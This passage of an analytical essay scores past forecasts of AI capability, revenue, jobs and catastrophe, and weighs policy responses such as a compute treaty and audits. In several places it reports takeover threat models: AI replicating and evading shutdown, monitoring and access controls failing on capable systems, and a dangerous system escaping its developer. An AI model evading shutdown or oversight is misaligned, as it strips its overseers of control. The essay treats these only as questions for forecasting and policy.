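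Those four results are closer to one big surprise than to four, because better language models improved all of them at once. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, expecting at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be removed from the air in 2024 as machines actually removed. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener likewise expected too little of electronics and too much of most other technology.

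Surveys of AI researchers have had mixed results. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compares two of them with events up to 2023. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Their estimates were too early for six of the 12 milestones whose timing Alexander could judge and too late for the other six, which is about as good as a median forecast can be.

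When the researcher Katja Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the new panel did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected and none came later. Some had already happened, such as a program beating top poker players, which happened in 2019 but had a median predicted date of 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five more milestones that the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

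Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something moderately hard. In the six years between the two surveys, their typical date for a milestone moved three years later. He also points to the huge effect of wording. In 2016, researchers gave a median date of 2061 when asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when the question was about every *occupation*.

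AI researchers were especially wrong about mathematics. In 2016 their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and by 2022 it was 2037. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem. AI solved one in September 2026.

### Todd's comparison

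Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

He is not a neutral judge. He founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He chose which forecasts to compare, and his finding that everyone was too cautious makes people who shared his view look good. But he also publishes his own wrong predictions, and the tournament results support his finding.

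Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey about benchmark scores was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but far too low for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The table includes both results, along with two of Todd's forecasts. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest programming problems.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
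|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI survey) | 40.7% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (Epoch AI survey) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number between the slower and faster trends. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score has doubled from 5% to 10%, the next equal step takes it to about 20%, not 15%. This method works only while scores are low, because a score of 94% can't double.

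Forecasters have since raised their predictions, but not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, which asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had made most of the year's expected progress in under three weeks.

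The superforecasters also stopped being the more cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Overconfidence is common on every side. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. Even before any of the questions had an answer, Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could show overconfidence both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought AI was a fad.

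### Did AI revenue really beat the forecasts?

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. He published his comparison two weeks after the news that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion, so his result is worth checking against the corrected figure.

His total doesn't include the $70 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion at the end of July and Anthropic and OpenAI together at $105 billion in August, which leaves about $40 billion for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates* explains that investors got roughly $70 billion by adding 70% growth to that $40 billion.

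But the $40 billion may be too high. According to Asianet Newsable, it came from investors' attempts to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. If the $40 billion was inflated in the same proportion as the $70 billion, OpenAI's own figure for August was about $29 billion, and the two companies' combined total was $94 billion.

OpenAI's later results suggest that the true figure was higher. The company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, an average rate of $40 billion a year. If the rate was $50 billion in September, it must have averaged about $35 billion in July and August. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion to that $35 billion gives $100 billion, which is Todd's number.

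By the end of September the total was about $115 billion. Even if OpenAI's method reduced Anthropic's share by the same ratio, to $46 billion, the total would be $96 billion. By either figure, the superforecasters' prediction was already too low with three months left.

Other revenue forecasts were too high. Todd himself predicted $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 and now thinks that was probably too optimistic. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, an assessment on the EA Forum, calls this his clearest miss because it compares the forecast with the single company with the highest revenue.

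### Amodei on code and jobs

Dario Amodei's forecasts about programming fit Todd's rule fairly well. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Amodei's forecast was roughly right if he meant Anthropic but too early if he meant the whole industry, which is the more natural reading.

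Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. In the same month, Amodei said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months. That period is nearly over, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. His prediction will probably be wrong, though perhaps not by much.

Amodei also predicted AGI too early. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls a 2023 podcast in which he described something much like AGI arriving in two to three years. When the three years ended in August 2026, it hadn't arrived by a demanding definition, such as AI that can do nearly any office job.

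His best-known forecast of AI's impact dates from May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10% or 20%. The forecast runs until 2030. So far, payroll data show that the number of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since late 2022, far less than half, and overall employment has held up. The forecast is also hard to score because he said "could" instead of giving a probability.

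### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Clara Collier (2026) reviewed its predictions with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of AI agents that check one another's work. All of these arrived roughly when he expected. He also predicted training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports to China, although he expected the limits in 2024 and they came in 2022.

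Many of his other forecasts failed. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it got worse. He thought developers would build agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. He also expected no self-driving cars, but Waymo's are now in daily use.

His largest miss was his political prediction that AI propaganda would become so effective that liberals and conservatives would end up on separate versions of the internet by 2026. Kokotajlo accepts that he was wrong, though he adds that subtle manipulation would be hard to detect. Collier notes that even relative skeptics had feared a flood of AI misinformation, and that AI seems to have changed the information people see much less than they expected.

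He was cautious about AI's economic impact and mostly right. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, which was too few, and no GDP growth from AI by 2026. The GDP forecast is correct if it counts only growth from using AI, since building data centres has certainly added to GDP.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious scenario, and its name misled many readers. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the next eight years has 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI still has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 or later.

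Kokotajlo's team grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. At 75% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario places 12 months after its start takes 16 months. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put the pace at about 65% on quantitative measures. The team averaged by category because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, but a plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

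By August the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, well above the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

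The forecasters gave themselves these grades, but an outsider's count is broadly similar. In April 2026 *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, including 14 that were fully confirmed. It rated four as behind, nine as too early to test and 13 as "emerging", a category that a harsher grader might have counted as misses.

Naam is much less impressed. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The forecasters had warned that task lengths on benchmarks and in real work might differ a lot, but they probably didn't expect a gap that large. So the scenario has predicted revenue and test scores much better than it has predicted how useful agents are inside AI companies, and its intelligence explosion depends on that usefulness.

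The team has also changed its dates considerably. In January 2026, it expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's Croatian report *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

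Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August they put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. If METR is right, that forecast has a penalty of at least 0.92, worse than Todd's mathematics forecast. If Ord's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, the model did better and the new dates are too early. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but after a swing of several years in ten months, the latest date deserves little weight.

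### The skeptics' record

Few skeptics publish probabilities, so most of their forecasts can only be marked right or wrong. Marcus has made more dated statements than most.

| When | What Marcus said | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong |
| August 2023 | Most customers outside programming and marketing may lose interest in generative AI | Mostly wrong |
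| March 2024 | GPT-5 will not appear that year, or will disappoint | Right |
| 2025 | Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI's mathematical success is "pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| 2025 | A fall in Nvidia's shares may mean the bubble is deflating | Wrong; the shares recovered |
| March 2026 | Forecasts of imminent AGI have been "widely off the mark" | Right about dates that have passed |
| November 2026 | A bubble in AI shares appears to be popping | Too early to say |

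His most serious error was about mathematics. Todd says that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs of 2026. "Pure fantasy" suggests a probability of a few percent at most. At 3%, the penalty would be 0.94, slightly worse than that of Todd, who is on the other side of the argument.

Marcus has been more accurate about specific products and deadlines than about whether progress would continue. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, after the year he named, and disappointed many users. He criticized *AI 2027* on the grounds that a scenario with so many steps would run late, and that held up for at least its first 16 months. But being right about deadlines is weaker evidence than it looks, because a skeptic who says "not yet" every year will usually be right until the predicted advance arrives.

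After GPT-5's disappointing release, some people dismissed forecasts of doom and imminent AGI too soon, since most of those forecasts were for 2027 or later. President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that the doomers' predictions had been wrong, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was now effectively disproved. Garrison Lovely quotes both in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an MIT Technology Review article.

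In March 2026 Marcus quoted the writer Casey Mock, who thinks doomers' forecasts have nearly all been wrong because they treat politics as predictable and people as sensible. Mock is wrong about the technical forecasts but has a point about politics, since Kokotajlo's clearest misses in both scenarios concern propaganda, China and public opinion.

Some forecasters who expected AI to matter less than its makers said were partly right about the technology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report put AGI around the 2050s, late by the standards of AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* explains that Cotra correctly expected computing power to drive progress, but assumed that better algorithms would make that power about 30% more effective each year. The real improvement was closer to 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies effectiveness by 3.7 and 200% a year multiplies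 it by 243, so one wrong input can move even a careful forecast by decades.

### Jobs, growth and daily life

Skeptics have a better record on impact, but so do many people who expected rapid progress. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. He says most forecasters agreed, and that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared. In 2021, Kokotajlo had said much the same about GDP. Moderate believers and skeptics made the same forecast here, so the result can't show which group understands AI better.

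Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* distinguishes predicting that AI will get much better very quickly from predicting that it will transform the world, and most of these scores fit that distinction. A good record of predicting AI's progress is only modest evidence that a forecaster is right about its effect on the world, which also depends on customers, employers and governments.

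Forecasts of AI use, like forecasts of its capability, have been too low. Most LEAP participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But wider use doesn't necessarily mean a large impact.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of LEAP experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But the experts gave only an 11% chance to the top of the scale, where AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans. That is far below what most doomers and utopians expect. None of these forecasts can be scored for years.

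Acemoglu's forecast is hard to score for a different reason. The gain he expects is too small to see in national statistics. If growth stays normal, his forecast will look right, but so will a forecast several times as large. Forecasts of a boom are easier to prove wrong, because a few years of ordinary growth would be enough.

### Extinction and utopia

No forecast of the worst or best outcomes has been tested, and accuracy on short-term questions doesn't seem to help in choosing between them. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants by accuracy, the better forecasters were about as worried about long-term risks as the others. Only 38 questions had been settled, so the comparison could have missed a weak link between accuracy and worry.

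The experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments.

One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question has a clear answer, but it measures one man's opinion. LEAP's AGI question is also about opinion, in this case whether most of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. People can also misread such questions. A commenter on the Forecasting Research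 Institute's *Introducing LEAP* welcomed a correction to how the institute had reported a question about what the panel would think rather than what would happen.

Some forecasts of disaster now have short deadlines. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AIs could potentially take over within six to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If people are still in charge in late 2027, that will count against him, though "potentially" makes it hard to say how much. People can only ever find a forecast of extinction wrong, because no one would be alive to confirm it. Every year of survival fits the skeptics' view, but it also fits the view of a doomer who expects the disaster in 2035.

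## What would change each camp's mind, and how to plan until then?

Researchers have looked for near-term events that would show which forecast of catastrophe is closer to the truth. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating online and talking on video calls.

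Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

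The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics weren't responsible for much of that drop. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The skeptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

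### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. In this study it had to be one that people could answer by 2030. A useful crux needs a fair chance of going either way, and a forecaster's estimates have to fit together:

risk now = (chance of the event × risk if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × risk if it doesn't)

Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an event should lower it at least slightly if the event doesn't occur.

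The table gives median answers for some of the events the participants considered. Before they took any of these events into account, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.1% and the worried group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, obtain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
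| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

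Whether METR would make this finding by the end of 2030 was the best crux for bringing the groups together. If it did, the skeptics' estimate would rise tenfold, and if it didn't, the worried group's estimate would fall to about 23%. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

This is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

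Each group would also be persuaded most by its own kind of expert. If leading safety researchers became much less worried, the worried group would too, but the skeptics wouldn't change their views. Mathematics and economic growth hardly mattered to either group, despite their prominence in public debate. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, but by the participants' own estimates this should have little effect on their fear of extinction.

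The skeptics in this study were not much like Marcus or Acemoglu. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. But the skeptics expected the consequences much later. Their median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years.

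The individual numbers are rough because they come from only 22 people, who spent about ten minutes on most of the estimates. The small movement after so many hours of discussion is more convincing, especially since the 2022 tournament had the same result.

### A joint statement by rivals

At a workshop in July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author published a statement in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and Carlini, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

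Both sides use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

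The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, because they expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

They all predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's results of October 2026 already contradict that prediction, unless mathematics doesn't count as science.

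The agreement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 may not last either, since Lifland and his colleagues have moved their forecasts earlier.

### What each camp has committed itself to

The dates in the table come from published statements, but some are conditional. *AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with that delay, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

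The date for automated programming, taken from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimates mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and early 2028 if they continue at 60%.

| Observation | Skeptics | Doomers | Utopians and AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Acemoglu: AI adds about 1% to GDP in ten years. Moll and Imas: no year of 15% growth per person up to 2033 | Output doubles yearly by the mid-2030s, even with a slowdown | Some expect 10% a year or more, with no agreed date |
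| Work | Narayanan and Kapoor: people still better at many jobs for 50 years | 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with a slowdown | Amodei: unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by 2030 |
| Agents working unattended | Narayanan and Kapoor: may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | Kokotajlo: automated programming between mid-2027 and early 2028 | Amodei: most software engineering from start to finish by January 2027 |
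| AI research | Narayanan and Kapoor: self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence; no measurable limit given | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than the best researchers, probably in 2027 | Major companies: automated research and superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 |
| Serious loss of control | Nothing testable | Christiano: takeover potentially possible by November 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares: no date | Nothing testable |

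Some of these commitments are weaker than they look. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow AI development, a missed date won't count against the forecast, and people will argue about how much of the delay was political.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will look "pretty much like" 2025. But they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could still lead to very different futures.

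Narayanan and Kapoor make one fairly sharp prediction: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that people have repeatedly mistaken the best forecasters of their day for the best possible. Superforecasters beat the pundits, and then better ways of combining many forecasts beat individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability improves along with people's tools, including AI. A fair contest would therefore have to specify in advance which tools the human team may use, because otherwise a team that mostly copied an AI's answers could count as a human success.

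A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but without an agreed test, the two sides could easily disagree about whether today's agents qualify.

Ordinary economic growth over the next two years would be a poor test because both sides think it likely. Suppose someone undecided between the two forecasts gives ordinary growth through 2028 a 98% chance if the skeptics are right and an 80% chance if *AI 2027* is right. Seeing that growth would raise their confidence in the skeptics only from 50% to 55%. If they gave automated programming by then a 5% chance under the skeptics' forecast and a 50% chance under *AI 2027*, its arrival would raise their confidence in *AI 2027* from 50% to 91%. These percentages are only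 illustrative, but they show why events inside AI companies are a better early test than GDP.

### The cost of acting on the wrong forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it) and to regulate particular uses of AI as problems appear. Many doomers want strict limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train models, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The paper argues that the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will is missing and that better training methods could weaken the treaty.

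*AI 2040* also relies on a deal with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that American officials in the scenario conclude that they can't control AI while the race continues, and that China would carry on if America slowed down alone.

Beliefs about AI don't determine policy. People who expect abundance have a reason to build quickly, since every year of delay postpones the cures they expect, but Amodei, who is more hopeful than almost anyone, has called for a slowdown. A government that doubts superintelligence may still want to build fast to stay ahead of a rival.

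| Policy | If AI is normal | If AI is powerful and hard to control | If AI is powerful and beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and gradual regulation | Little wasted | Defences may be too weak or too late | Some benefits arrive later |
| Pause or strict limits | Less competition, fewer useful products and new government powers for no good reason | More time to make AI safe, if rivals comply | Cures and growth arrive years later |
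| Fast building | Wasted investment and more ordinary harm | Possibly everyone's lives | Benefits arrive soonest |

Whether strict limits on AI would save more lives than they lose depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the limits would delay advanced AI by ten years and halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. That would save 4.8 million lives on average at the median skeptic's estimate of 0.12%, and 800 million at the worried group's 20%. Suppose the delay also held back medicines that would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. That would mean 6 million additional deaths over the ten years. The skeptic would narrowly reject the limits, while the worried participant would expect them to save more than 100 times as many lives as they lose.

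So even a very low estimate of the risk doesn't make it negligible. Several skeptics in the study said this, and one called 1% a high risk. But the calculation assumes that strict limits would reduce the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

### Should governments wait for proof?

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic controls would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Restricting advanced models to a few companies would reduce competition and leave most products dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect all of them. Only those companies' staff would have the deep access that safety research needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject basing policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because those estimates rest on neither similar past cases nor precise models.

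Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that such controls tend to grow. They think the public gets access to new capabilities within months of their first appearance, so governments trying to contain them would soon have to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps the publication of research. Nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. American officials also tried to restrict encryption, and investigated a programmer for releasing it, before it became the basis of online banking.

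The comparison with uranium is a little unfair. The proposed treaty would track the most advanced AI chips because very few factories can make them. But a capability that needs a huge data centre today may need far less computing later, so controls on chips would probably only delay the danger.

The AI Futures Project replies that waiting for certainty can be a serious mistake. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the growth in COVID-19 cases and expected a disaster with people who doubted one was coming because disasters are rare. Governments that waited for proof of a pandemic lost time they needed to prepare.

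The COVID-19 example is convenient, as the AI Futures Project partly admits by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. The virus was also already spreading, and there had been earlier pandemics to learn from. But the example exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the lack of a reliable estimate of a risk is no reason to act as if the risk were zero.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offers a compromise on misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that a task that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She wants to use this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. Her plan needs no permanent ban, but it would help much less if the first dangerous system escaped its developer's control.

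### Measures that both sides accept

In their joint statement, both sides support a long list of policies. They want AI developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test models during and after training. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, give outside researchers legal protection and hire people who understand AI. They agree that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only one side expects an explosion.

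Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest practical defences that would be useful whichever camp is right, because they would help against ordinary criminals and careless mistakes as well as advanced AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws.

*AI 2027* argues that such measures aren't enough. It expects monitoring and access controls to work on weaker systems but fail on much more capable ones, so it considers it essential to give AI the right goals before strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would help, but they believe people can control AI without it. The two sides also disagree about open models, which spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a dangerous system impossible to recall if it isn't.

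Audits would help settle some of these disagreements. The best crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study depends on whether a group like METR has enough access to test if AI can replicate and evade shutdown. Public reporting would also let outsiders check claims like those METR has made about Anthropic's research. Governments could decide in advance which test results would justify stricter limits. Skeptics would then have to accept those limits only if the evidence appeared.

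In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. They blame the government's difficulty coordinating many agencies and passing ordinary laws. A president can restrict a few AI companies much faster than Congress can prepare thousands of hospitals for cyberattacks. If governments neglect modest measures, they are more likely to take drastic ones in an emergency, with less evidence about whether those will work.
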